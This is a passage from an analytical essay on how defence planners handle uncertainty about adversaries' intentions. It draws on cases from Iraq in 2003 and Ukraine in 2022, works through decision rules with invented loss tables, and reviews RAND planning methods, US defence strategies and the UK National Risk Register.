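Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence analysts used a judgment about Saddam Hussein's intentions in place of evidence about his capabilities. He had used chemical weapons and had spent years obstructing inspectors. In 1991 inspectors had also found that his nuclear programme was further advanced than the agencies had believed. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

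The dispute over aluminium tubes shows how the assumption worked. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them, and the CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were better suited to artillery rockets, which turned out to be their purpose. The department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, while the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. When inspectors found nothing, many analysts took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. NSC 68 had shifted the burden of proof in the same way on the question of Soviet restraint.

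Saddam was reluctant to let Iran see how weak he was, so he did have something to hide. An analyst could correctly judge that he was hostile, secretive and interested in such weapons, and still be wrong about whether he had any. The case also weakens the claim that overestimating a threat only adds protection, because this overestimate helped to justify a war. Its influence on the decision is disputed, and President George W. Bush might have invaded anyway.

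Twenty years later, American and British agencies judged Russia's intentions correctly but overestimated its military capability. From the autumn of 2021 they warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and in February 2022 President Biden said publicly that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade. Many people in Kyiv, Paris and Berlin doubted this until the last days before the invasion. But American officials told Congress that Kyiv could fall within days. Russian forces failed to take the city and withdrew from the area around it by early April.

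In Smith's terms, the agencies estimated Russia's gross capability well but its net capability poorly. They could count the battalions at the border, but how far those battalions would get depended on Russian planning and supply, which were worse than expected, and on Ukrainian resistance. General Scott Berrier, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. Overestimating Russia harmed Ukraine. Officials who expected Ukraine to be defeated quickly had less reason to send heavy weapons, and some were planning how to support a resistance under occupation.

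The French made the opposite pair of judgments. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, said after the invasion that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be so costly that Moscow would choose another option. They were right about the cost but wrong to assume that Putin saw it too. An analyst who infers what a leader will do from what his forces can achieve needs to know what the leader *believes* they can achieve. A leader surrounded by frightened subordinates may know less about this than a foreign intelligence service does.

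### What these cases can show

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. Commissions investigate surprise attacks and missing weapons, but rarely the years in which analysts correctly expected nothing to happen. Someone who looked only at the disasters would conclude that estimates of intentions are nearly worthless. We also cannot tell whether worst-case or best-case assumptions fail more often, because nobody has counted how often planners used each.

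Successes can be hard to recognise as well. An official review from October 1980, since released by the CIA, praised the agencies for warning at least ten days before the invasion of Afghanistan that the Soviet Union was prepared to invade. Garthoff lists the same invasion among the crises in which the agencies could watch the build-up but could not say whether Moscow would use the troops. Both descriptions may be fair, since being *prepared* to invade mostly means being able to.

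A correct warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it correct. In late 1980, Soviet forces gathered around Poland, Washington publicly warned Moscow not to intervene, and Soviet troops stayed out. This may have been a successful warning or a false alarm. The Israeli alert in the spring of 1973 is similarly uncertain, because historians disagree about whether Sadat was then planning to attack.

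Defenders of worst-case planning can likewise credit Western arms with keeping the peace throughout the Cold War. Garthoff reports no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't disprove it. The defence doesn't work for estimates of Soviet capabilities, however, because deterrence might explain why Moscow did not fire its missiles in 1961, but hardly why it had four of them instead of 500.

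For that reason, the CIA's 1989 review is better evidence than any of the famous failures. The review examined a complete series of annual estimates, not just the ones that ended badly, and checked them against forces that people could count. It found that estimates of the pace of modernisation erred in the same direction for 13 years. That is strong evidence that leaning towards the worst case distorted American estimates of one adversary's weapons. It cannot show that preparing for the worst was a mistake, because that also depends on what the extra forces cost and what would have happened without them.

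## How can measures be chosen without deciding what the adversary intends?

Planners can weigh a measure's cost against the harm it would prevent before they know whether the adversary is hostile. Suppose a government can leave its forces as they are, build them up fully, or hedge, which means taking a measure that limits the loss if a planning assumption proves false. Here the hedge is to order the parts that take longest to make and keep the factories open, so that a later build-up would go faster. The invented figures below put cost and harm on the same scale.

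| Measure | Loss if the adversary is hostile | Loss if its aims are limited |
|---|---|---|
| No build-up | 100 | 0 |
| Full build-up | 20 | 30 |
| Hedge | 45 | 8 |

The full build-up does worse against a limited adversary than against a hostile one because it causes an unnecessary arms race and spoils a settlement. The figure of 30 includes both effects.

### Expected loss

A planner who can estimate the probability of hostility, *p*, can weight each loss by its probability and add the results. The expected loss is 100*p* with no build-up, 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 10*p* with the full build-up, and 45*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 37*p* with the hedge. No build-up and the hedge have the same expected loss when 100*p* = 8 + 37*p*, which gives *p* = 8/63, or about 0.13. The hedge and the full build-up have the same expected loss when 8 + 37*p* = 30 − 10*p*, which gives *p* = 22/47, or about 0.47.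 No build-up is therefore best when *p* is below about 0.13, the hedge is best between about 0.13 and 0.47, and the full build-up is best above that.

The planner only needs to know which of these ranges the probability falls in. In the earlier example that started at 0.30, a peace declaration moved the estimate to 0.29 and an arms build-up moved it to 0.39. The hedge is still the best choice in both cases. Only the force cut, which lowered the estimate to 0.08, would change the decision. The American term "unlikely", which covers 20 to 45 percent, is also within the range where the hedge is best, so a planner could act on the word without asking for a number. But the Board members who approved "a serious possibility" in 1951 had odds from 20 to 80 percent in mind, and with these losses, odds that far apart would have called for different measures.

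The answer also depends heavily on the losses. If being caught unprepared cost 1,000 instead of 100, the hedge would beat doing nothing at any probability above about 0.008, so anyone who can make a disaster sound bad enough can justify preparing for it. NSC 68 relied on this kind of argument. An average can also be low even when one of the possible losses is more than a government could survive. At a probability of 0.30, the hedge has an expected loss of 19.1, but the actual loss will be either 45 or 8.

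### Two rules that need no probabilities

Planners who can't defend any probability can choose the measure whose worst loss is smallest, a rule called minimax. The worst losses are 100 with no build-up, 30 with the full build-up and 45 with the hedge, so minimax leads to the full build-up. Minimax is fairer than the rule many Cold War estimators followed, because it counts the harm of an unnecessary build-up, which is the full build-up's worst case here.

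Minimax makes most sense against an opponent who can see the defences and choose the most damaging action. It makes less sense when the adversary's aims are already fixed but unknown, because it depends only on the worst figure for each option. If the loss from an unnecessary build-up were 44 instead of 30, minimax would still favour the build-up over the hedge, whose worst loss is 45. The planner would accept an extra loss of 36 against a limited adversary to reduce the worst-case loss by 1.

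Minimax regret compares each measure with the best choice in hindsight. The best choice is the full build-up against a hostile adversary, with a loss of 20, and doing nothing against a limited one, with a loss of zero. A measure's regret is how much its loss exceeds that of the best choice, and the planner chooses the measure whose largest regret is smallest.

| Measure | Regret if hostile | Regret if limited | Largest regret |
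|---|---|---|---|
| No build-up | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Full build-up | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Hedge | 25 | 8 | 25 |

This rule leads to the hedge. It suits a government that wants to avoid a very large mistake in either direction and thinks it can't dismiss either possibility. But it gives a remote possibility as much influence as a likely one, and adding an option that nobody will choose can change the result.

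Suppose an official adds a crash mobilisation, with a loss of 5 against a hostile adversary and 60 against a limited one. The best possible result against a hostile adversary is now 5, so the hedge's largest regret rises from 25 to 40. The largest regret for the full build-up stays at 30, and for the mobilisation it is 60. Under minimax regret, the planner should now choose the full build-up over the hedge, although neither option has changed. Expected loss and minimax don't have this flaw, because a new option can rank first but cannot change the order of the others. Anyone using minimax regret should therefore check who wrote the list of options and whether the government would seriously consider all of them.

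### Finding the assumptions that matter

All three rules start from a short list of measures and possible adversaries, but a real plan also depends on beliefs that nobody has written down. Around 1989 RAND, an American research institute, began developing a way to find these beliefs while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the method in five steps. Planners take an existing plan and ask what would have to be true for it to make sense.

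The first step is to list the plan's assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies the plan, whether or not people think it is true, because planners often treat a firm opinion as a fact. Their example is the claim that the Russian army will be the most significant military threat to the United States. They found 23 assumptions in a draft Army doctrine, eight of them unstated. One unstated assumption was that the United States would have at least rough parity in long-range weapons with any enemy.

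They then ask which assumptions are important, which are those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar calls these assumptions load-bearing in his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, but its assumption that it would fight alongside other nations was not, because it would have operated in much the same way alone.

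In the second step, planners look for load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, which means a plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers. To help people think beyond current trends, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before advising the Army. The team also warned against dismissing unlikely failures too early. For example, the Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat would not have seemed the most plausible way for that assumption to fail.

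For each assumption that is both vulnerable and load-bearing, planners take the other three steps. They agree in advance on signposts, which are events or measurements to treat as signs that the assumption is failing. They look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, or less likely if its failure would be welcome. They also choose hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail. Clearing a space indoors before a picnic is a hedging action, because it limits the damage if it rains but doesn't make rain less likely.

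Planners can't take every precaution, so Dewar and colleagues suggest a test for deciding which to take now. Planners can delay a measure if they expect a warning early enough to act on. If they expect no warning, they can delay it only if they could still carry it out quickly enough after the assumption had failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

Britain's Ten Year Rule shows how the method would work for an assumption about intentions. The rule assumed no great war within ten years. That assumption was load-bearing, because the service budgets depended on it, and vulnerable, because Japan or Germany could choose war sooner. Possible signposts were a Japanese attack on a neighbour and German rearmament beyond the limits of the 1919 peace treaty. Britain's 1922 agreement with Japan and other powers to limit their navies was in effect a shaping action.

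The warning test separates two kinds of spending that the rule treated alike. Spending on most aircraft and tanks could wait for a warning, but spending on designers, skilled workers and factories could not, because a country cannot quickly replace them once they are gone. A small, steady flow of orders to keep the arms firms in business would have been a sensible hedge.

Britain dropped the Ten Year Rule after Japan seized Manchuria, but ministers had not agreed beforehand what else they would do after such a warning. A signpost is of little use unless planners have already decided how to respond to it. This is easy to say in hindsight, and no planning method would have supplied the money to rearm.

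Signposts for intentions are also harder to find than signposts for capabilities. At an Army workshop, participants who imagined American long-range weapons losing their advantage could list fairly clear signs, such as demonstrations of new technology and the arrival of new systems in foreign armies. Those who imagined the Army losing its main role abroad could not identify any single event that would settle whether this was happening. An adversary can fake a signpost, so the best signposts are those it would lose a lot by faking.

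Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove in the short term that their method works, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. Such judgments are weak evidence, as they were for the intelligence agencies' analytic techniques. The main argument for the method is that listing assumptions takes little effort and that planners can't prepare for the failure of an assumption nobody has noticed.

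### Testing a plan against many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes use computers to search for a plan's weaknesses. Their method, robust decision making, is meant for deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities. They may also disagree about how the world works or which outcomes are best. Analysts look for a plan that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best for any of them.

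The analysts first list the available measures, the uncertainties outside their control, the ways of scoring an outcome, and the models that connect them. They test each candidate plan against hundreds to millions of combinations of the uncertainties and look for the conditions in which it does badly. Then they revise the plan and test it again. Decision-makers get a promising plan and a description of the futures in which it would still fail.

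The earlier example shows this on a small scale. The hedge depends on a warning that comes early enough for the factories to respond. Suppose that with a late warning, the hedge loses 80 against a hostile adversary instead of 45. It is then not the best choice at any probability of hostility. A planner who discovers this could revise the hedge by building some of the weapons now and storing them. This raises the loss against a limited adversary from 8 to 12, but lowers the loss against a hostile one from 45 to 40 with an early warning and from 80 to 55 with a late one. The table gives the expected losses when the probability of hostility is 0.30.

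| Measure | Early warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| No build-up | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Full build-up | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Original hedge | 19.1 | 29.6 |
| Revised hedge | 20.4 | 24.9 |

The revised hedge is slightly worse than the original if the warning comes early, but better than every other option if the warning comes late. But a planner who thought hostility more likely than not would do better with the full build-up.

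In a demonstration, Lempert and colleagues tested policies for economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies was robust. The most promising plan set environmental targets for the first ten years and adjusted policy each year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. The team then asked colleagues to invent surprises that might make this plan fail.

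*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren et al., 2016) applied the method to the mix of bombs and missiles that American aircraft should carry. Planners usually predict demand for precision weapons from a few specific war scenarios, according to Loeb (2005). The 2016 study instead simulated many thousands of 20-year series of military campaigns and tested different stockpiles against them. It identified a robust strategy, but the strategy's success depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing them after each campaign.

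A planner who considers one war at a time could easily miss the restocking rules, which matter only if another war follows. Restocking has since become a practical concern. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression* reports that, according to Pentagon officials, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have used up about half the stock of some American offensive weapons, including Tomahawk cruise missiles. But the 2016 study was a proof of concept that tested the strategy only in a model, so it doesn't show how the strategy would perform in real wars.

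### Planning for prediction to fail

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks governments should also change what they buy and how they buy it. His *Driving in the Dark* (2011) offers ten propositions about prediction and national security. In the first five, he argues that people naturally rely on predictions and always want more than anyone can supply, and that the Pentagon is especially prone to this. He expects long-term security predictions to keep failing, and says that planning for several scenarios is good practice but will not prevent these failures.

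As evidence, Danzig lists events that American defence planners in 1990 did not foresee, including the break-up of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The list is selective, and he himself warns against judging forecasters only by their famous successes. His better evidence is Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts, who did hardly better than simple statistical rules at forecasting political and economic events. The Canadian analysts' good record on short-range forecasts does not contradict Danzig, because he is concerned with equipment that stays in service for decades.

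His other five propositions are recommendations:

- Make decisions faster, but delay those that can wait. Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq between mid-2005 and early 2008, yet the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for better-protected vehicles.
- Build factories that can switch products. A Pentagon research programme showed that it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks.
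- Prefer adaptable equipment. The B-52 bomber has taken on missions that its designers could not have imagined, while the F-22 fighter suits a much narrower range.
- Build more equipment for short use, so that replacements can reflect what planners have learned.
- Pay for competing designs. The Army wanted a heavily armoured vehicle for Iraq, while the Marines wanted one light enough for their helicopters to carry, and this gave commanders more choice when they needed something different in Afghanistan.

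Danzig's discussion of germ warfare comes closest to choosing a measure without guessing the adversary's plans. American detectors looked for a fixed list of germs, which an attacker could avoid by altering a germ or making a new one. But any germ the attacker chose would have to make people ill, so Danzig suggested routine blood tests for police officers and firefighters, which might reveal widespread infection before anyone had symptoms. The tests would still depend on the assumption that the attacker wants to make people ill, but that is much safer than assuming the attacker will use a germ on the list.

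### What robustness costs

A plan made to work in many possible futures usually costs more than one made only for the future that occurs. RAND's *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense* acknowledges that a portfolio designed for many possibilities may not be best for any single objective, and that the budget limits how many possibilities it can cover. Danzig accepts that real competition means starting more programmes than the government can finish, which critics will call waste.

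The hedge in the example has the same political problem. It is never the best choice in hindsight, so an official who chooses it may be criticised whatever the adversary does, even if it was the best decision on the evidence available. If the adversary proves hostile, critics can say a full build-up would have reduced the loss by 25. If its aims prove limited, they can say the government wasted 8.

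A plan is also robust only against the futures its planners thought to include. For much of the Cold War, the Pentagon judged most of its investments against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and assumed that forces able to handle that could handle anything smaller. The Abrams tank suited that war, but in Iraq and Afghanistan it needed more fuel than local supply systems could easily deliver. Danzig quotes RAND analysts who said any small set of scenarios is ultimately arbitrary. Their answer was to generate thousands or millions of scenarios by computer, but a computer can vary only what its programmers have put into the model.

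Planners have to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and this brings back some of the argument about intentions. If they include only futures with a hostile adversary, the full build-up will look robust however many simulations they run. Including every future they can imagine doesn't avoid the problem, because each extreme future tends to make a robust plan more expensive, and a plan that must do well in all of them comes close to worst-case planning.

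## How do defence reviews and national risk registers represent threats of unknown intent?

During the 1990s the Pentagon built American forces mainly around two possible wars, one in Northeast Asia and one in Southwest Asia, which in practice meant North Korea and Iraq. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), one of a series Congress required every four years, changed that approach. In the foreword, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld announced a shift from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning. Threat-based planners pick a likely enemy and work out how to beat it. Capabilities-based planners ask what their forces must be able to do across many possible threats, and they care more about how an adversary might fight than about who it is or where the war takes place.

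The Department of Defense reasoned that it could not know which country or group would threaten American interests decades later, but that it could anticipate the means an adversary might use. Sadler similarly advised watching where China's money and materials were going. But he had a specific country's forces in mind, while the Department proposed planning against forces that perhaps no one had yet.

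The report is dated 30 September 2001, but Rumsfeld wrote that his staff had largely finished it before the attacks of 11 September. He thought the attacks confirmed the new approach. They supported the claim that planners can't name the next adversary, but they are weaker evidence that planners can foresee its methods, because the Pentagon had no defence ready against hijacked airliners.

### From scenarios to a budget

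Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, worked out how the Pentagon could do this in practice. His *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of circumstances, "while working within an economic framework that necessitates choice". Without that economic constraint, planners who took every possible threat seriously would ask for the means to counter all of them.

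Planners start with a mission, such as stopping an armoured invasion of an ally, and vary the circumstances in which they might have to carry it out. They then test each option in all these circumstances, a process that resembles robust decision making. Finally, they compare the options for this mission with those for other missions and choose a portfolio that the government can afford.

In the invented example below, the circumstances are whether there is any warning and whether neighbouring countries let the defenders use their air bases. The budget is 30.

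| Option | Cost | Warning, bases open | Warning, bases closed | No warning, bases open | No warning, bases closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range fighters | 10 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Equipment stored in the ally's territory | 18 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Long-range bombers | 30 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A planner who had tested only the first case would buy the fighters, because they are the cheapest option that works in that case. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), a committee report advising the US Navy, blames the old method's reliance on single scenarios more than its use of named threats.

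Now suppose the government also needs mine-clearing ships that cost 12. It can buy either the bombers only or both the stored equipment and the ships. The planner can't tell from the table which is better, and has to judge how much the fourth case matters. That depends on whether an adversary would attack without warning after pressing the neighbours to close their bases. The planner therefore still has to consider intentions, but this question is much narrower than whether the adversary is hostile.

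In *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, Davis later urged the Pentagon to make more use of fairly simple models and of wargames with human players. An analyst can run a simple model across many more cases than a detailed one, and players can try moves that nobody put into a model.

### Why the names came back

*Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy*, a 2015 USNI News essay, called the 2001 approach "intellectually lazy" because it let the Pentagon stop studying actual adversaries. This is unfair to Davis, whose method takes a good deal of work. But a planner who leaves out the adversary's identity also leaves out its geography, its military habits and what its leaders are willing to risk. A war over Taiwan, for example, would depend heavily on the width of the strait and the small number of air bases within range, details that a plan for an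 unnamed enemy would omit.

The Pentagon's 2001 planning also relied on a stated assumption about capabilities, that the United States would not face a "peer competitor" in the near future. In Dewar's terms the assumption was load-bearing, because forces suited to many smaller opponents might not be enough against one very strong one. It became less true as China's forces grew.

In its 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon said competition with China and Russia had replaced terrorism as its main concern. It said China sought to dominate its region and eventually to displace the United States as the leading world power. In 2022 the White House concluded that only China both wanted to reshape the international order and was gaining the means to do so.

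Planners can name an adversary and still plan around capabilities. The Navy's advisers assumed that planners should consider a range of specific threats, and Davis's method works just as well if the adversary in every case is China and the planner varies how it fights.

### What the newest strategies assume

Recent American strategies still name China, but the Trump administration relies less on claims about what China wants. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) organises its argument around three questions, none of them about what an adversary wants: what the United States should want, what means it has, and how to connect the two.

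The 2025 US National Security Strategy says, under the heading "Peace Through Strength", that countries or other actors "sufficiently deterred" from threatening American interests will not do so. This is true by definition, since a country that does threaten those interests was not sufficiently deterred. A planner needs to know how much strength would be enough to deter a particular adversary. Sadat attacked Israel in 1973, though he knew it was stronger, because he had found an aim he could achieve anyway.

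Another principle is to judge rivals by their capability. The White House wrote that it could not allow any nation to become so dominant that it *could* threaten American interests. According to The Daily Wire's *‘Most Formidable Fighting Force’* (2026), the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 likewise states the goal of preventing anyone, including China, "from being able to dominate us or our allies". Officials can apply this standard without working out what Beijing plans to do, but they still have to decide how much power is too much.

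Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) says the strategy takes a softer tone towards China than in earlier years and calls for deterrence "through strength, not confrontation". *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, also finds notable differences from past administrations, but says the Pentagon still stresses deterring China.

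The Pentagon does make one conditional judgment about intentions, which is that several opponents might act at once in different regions, either by agreement or because one sees an opportunity while American forces are busy. According to Lawfare (2026), its answer is that allies must carry more of the burden, so the plan depends on the intentions of America's friends as well as its enemies. The Pentagon ends the strategy by asking potential opponents only to respect its reasonable interests, and says it will be ready if they refuse. It prepares for either response but does not estimate how likely each is. The reasoning may be fuller elsewhere, because the public text is an unclassified summary of a secret document, as KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* (2026) points out.

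The British Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls Russia "an immediate and pressing threat" and China "a sophisticated and persistent challenge". It bases its view of Russia largely on the country's behaviour, since the invasion of Ukraine showed that Russia would use force to get what it wanted. The labels show which country is the greater concern, but not how likely either is to attack.

British ministers have since begun rebuilding the "war books", which set out what each part of government would do in a conflict. Angela Eagle, the Security Minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that this didn't mean she expected a conflict "any minute". She said Britain needed a war book so that officials would not have to improvise if one came (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Her distinction between preparing for a war and predicting one is sound, but outsiders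 find it hard to check which of the two ministers are doing. Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that the government had published too little about its security plans, particularly on China.

### How Britain scores an attack

A defence review usually concentrates on a few adversaries. The British government also compares possible attacks with floods, pandemics and power cuts in a classified document called the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

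For each risk, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials use such a scenario for every risk so that they don't compare the best case for one with the worst case for another, according to guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. Departments must base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, data or past events.

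Officials then score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, based on its effects on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. They also score its likelihood, which is the chance that this specific scenario, rather than any attack at all, happens at least once during the assessment period. A small cyber attack on a water company might be almost certain, while the scenario on the register has a 2 percent chance.

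Officials judge the likelihood of an attack by considering whether anyone intends to carry it out, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable the target is. The published score does not show how much intention contributed. An attack by a willing but weak adversary can therefore get the same score as one by a strong adversary with no interest in attacking, even though the two call for different precautions.

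The scale for likelihood also fits awkwardly with the Probability Yardstick that British intelligence analysts use.

| Score on the register | Likelihood | Matching terms on the Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
| 5 | Over 25% | All terms from unlikely to almost certain |

If intelligence analysts report a "remote chance" of an attack, the department doesn't know whether to score it 1, 2 or 3. It has to ask for a finer judgment, and Kent would have doubted that the evidence could support one. The register is designed for rare disasters, so it makes sense to divide up the low probabilities. Past frequencies can help an official distinguish a 0.5 percent flood from a 3 percent one, but they rarely exist for a hostile state's decision to attack.

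The scale also loses information at the low end. Chances of one in 600 and one in a million both score 1, and scenarios that officials consider too far-fetched get no score. A natural hazard excluded this way is usually very rare, but an attack may be excluded only because officials could not imagine an adversary choosing it. Smith warned against ruling out choices on those grounds.

UK officials assess the likelihood of attacks over two years and of other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* used five years for every risk in 2015. Officials later switched to two years for everything, then returned to five for non-malicious risks only, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*. The shorter period is reasonable for intentions, but using two periods makes scores hard to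 compare. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 5 percent chance over two years becomes about 12 percent over five, and a 25 percent chance becomes about 51 percent. An attack with a likelihood score of 4 can therefore be considerably more likely in any one year than a flood with the same score. Two years is also too short a period for deciding on a precaution that takes five years to build.

The government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public register. Its guide gives a number on the risk matrix to a conventional attack on infrastructure, but none to a conventional attack on the British mainland, so the public scores are least helpful on one of the threats that depend most on another government's intentions.

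Some entries in a risk register change for reasons unrelated to an adversary's intentions. Defence Online (2026) reports that the British government added seven risks this year, including interference in British democracy, and removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain had come to depend on them less. Removing that risk did not require officials to judge that Russia had become less hostile. They can measure how much Russian gas Britain buys, and they can reduce it.

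The government also plans for consequences that many risks share. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether the cause was a storm, a fault or sabotage. Danzig's proposal for routine blood tests also did not depend on which germ the attacker chose. But this approach helps mainly with responding to an attack. Officials still need some idea of who might attack to prevent it or to decide how heavily to guard a particular site.

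### Attackers who change targets

An attacker can see which targets are well defended and choose a less protected one, so the chance of an attack on a target depends partly on its defences. Risk scores leave this out by treating the chance of an attack as independent of defences, like the chance of a storm.

Suppose an attacker will strike one of two targets, the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Any attack has a 0.5 chance of success, and a successful one causes a loss of 100. The risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 for the first target and 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 for the second, or 50 in total.

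The government then protects the first target so well that an attack there has only a 0.1 chance of success. If the probabilities of attack stay the same, the risk falls to 8 + 10 = 18. But if the attacker notices and switches to the second target, the risk is 1 × 0.5 × 100 = 50 again. The spending has then not reduced the risk at all, although the government calculated a reduction of almost two-thirds.

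Suppose the same money could instead have reduced an attack's chance of success to 0.3 at both targets. The risk would be 30 whatever the attacker did. If a share *s* of the attacks aimed at the first target would move to the second, the risk with the first plan is 18 + 32*s*, so protecting both targets is better when *s* is above 0.375.

That share depends on what the attacker wants. A group that hates one embassy may not be interested in other buildings, while a group that wants as many casualties as possible will probably move to whichever crowd is easiest to attack. Some attackers may also give up because a new plan would take too long. The example shows that a planner can't work out the benefit of a defence from the probabilities that applied before it existed. Because some attackers may not switch targets, it isn't an argument for protecting everything equally.

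In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, criticised a large Department of Homeland Security study of bioterrorism for treating terrorists' decisions as random events. The department had divided an attack into a long chain of steps, including the terrorists' choice of target and germ, and relied on experts to estimate the probabilities. The Council wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and look for the best way to achieve their aims. It also advised the government not to base decisions on the study until the department had corrected this and other faults.

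The Council was right about the error, but its remedy needs information that the government may not have, because an analyst who models an intelligent adversary has to specify what the adversary is trying to achieve. It is simple to assume that the adversary always picks the most damaging target, which leads to minimax, but this is a worst-case assumption. Analysts could instead run the model with several different aims and look for defences that do well against most of them.

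The British method can go wrong in the same way. Each department is responsible for its own risks. If one protects the power grid, the score for an attack on the grid should fall, but the government's guide does not mention a step where another department then raises the score for an attack on the water supply. The outside experts who review the scores might notice the problem, but only if they look at the two risks together.

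### What the critics found, and what changed

David Blagden, a British security scholar, raised a broader version of this objection in *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment* (2018). He argued that multiplying likelihood by impact works much better for natural hazards than for threats from states, whose leaders make choices and respond to what Britain does. The resulting scores can also make guesses about these choices look like measurements.

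In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee objected to the two-year period over which the government then assessed risks, to the secrecy of the process, and to the habit of considering each risk separately when one emergency can set off another. It wanted officials to focus more on the country's own vulnerabilities and to build general resilience, because they would never predict every danger.

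The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's main scenario was an influenza outbreak that might kill up to 750,000 people. The 2017 register also had a scenario for new infectious diseases other than influenza, with up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The Inquiry criticised the government for relying on single scenarios and for planning to cope with a disaster instead of preventing it.

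Both scenarios were meant to be reasonable worst cases. The worst plausible influenza outbreak involved more deaths than Covid-19, but preparing for it did not give Britain a system for mass testing. Similarly, officials who have prepared for the worst plausible cyber attack on the grid may not be ready for a smaller campaign of sabotage against undersea cables.

The government has accepted part of this criticism. The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), acknowledges that the pandemic scenario was based on influenza and says officials now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. Officials are reviewing the NSRA's method so that it can include several scenarios for one risk, but any changes will start only in 2027. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) reports that since 2025 they have updated risks as evidence arrives. The Cabinet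 Office now shares responsibility for the largest emergencies with the lead department, and in 2025 it ran the biggest pandemic exercise in British history. Ministers plan an exercise in 2027 to rehearse the response to an attack on the homeland.

Officials also check whether the country could cope. In the National Capabilities Assessment of 2026, they examined 23 response capabilities against the demands of the reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, they set up a red team to challenge the results, with support from the government's science office. This kind of assessment depends much less on knowing an adversary's intentions, because a government can inspect its own stockpiles and emergency plans but not an adversary's. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the findings, but the assessment is internal, so outsiders can't judge how serious the gaps were.

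Governments can also misjudge conditions in their own country. Eagle told the Lords committee that during the pandemic, central government estimated that 8,000 or 9,000 people in the Wirral, in north-west England, would need to shield at home, but the real number was three or four times higher. A department can also pass the assessment and still be unprepared if the scenarios describe the wrong kind of attack.

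Several emergencies at once would be harder still. A storm and an attack might coincide by chance, or a hostile state could wait for a storm before attacking. Baroness Paul, a member of the committee, pointed out that people the government counts on as reservists may already have other duties in a crisis. If officials assess each capability separately, they may count the same people twice.

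## What if the measures change what the adversary intends?

A government's measures can change what an adversary wants. This differs from diverting an attacker from a guarded target to an unguarded one, which leaves its aim the same. New tanks across the border may lead a neighbour that had no thought of war to start preparing for one, or may deter a neighbour that was tempted to attack.

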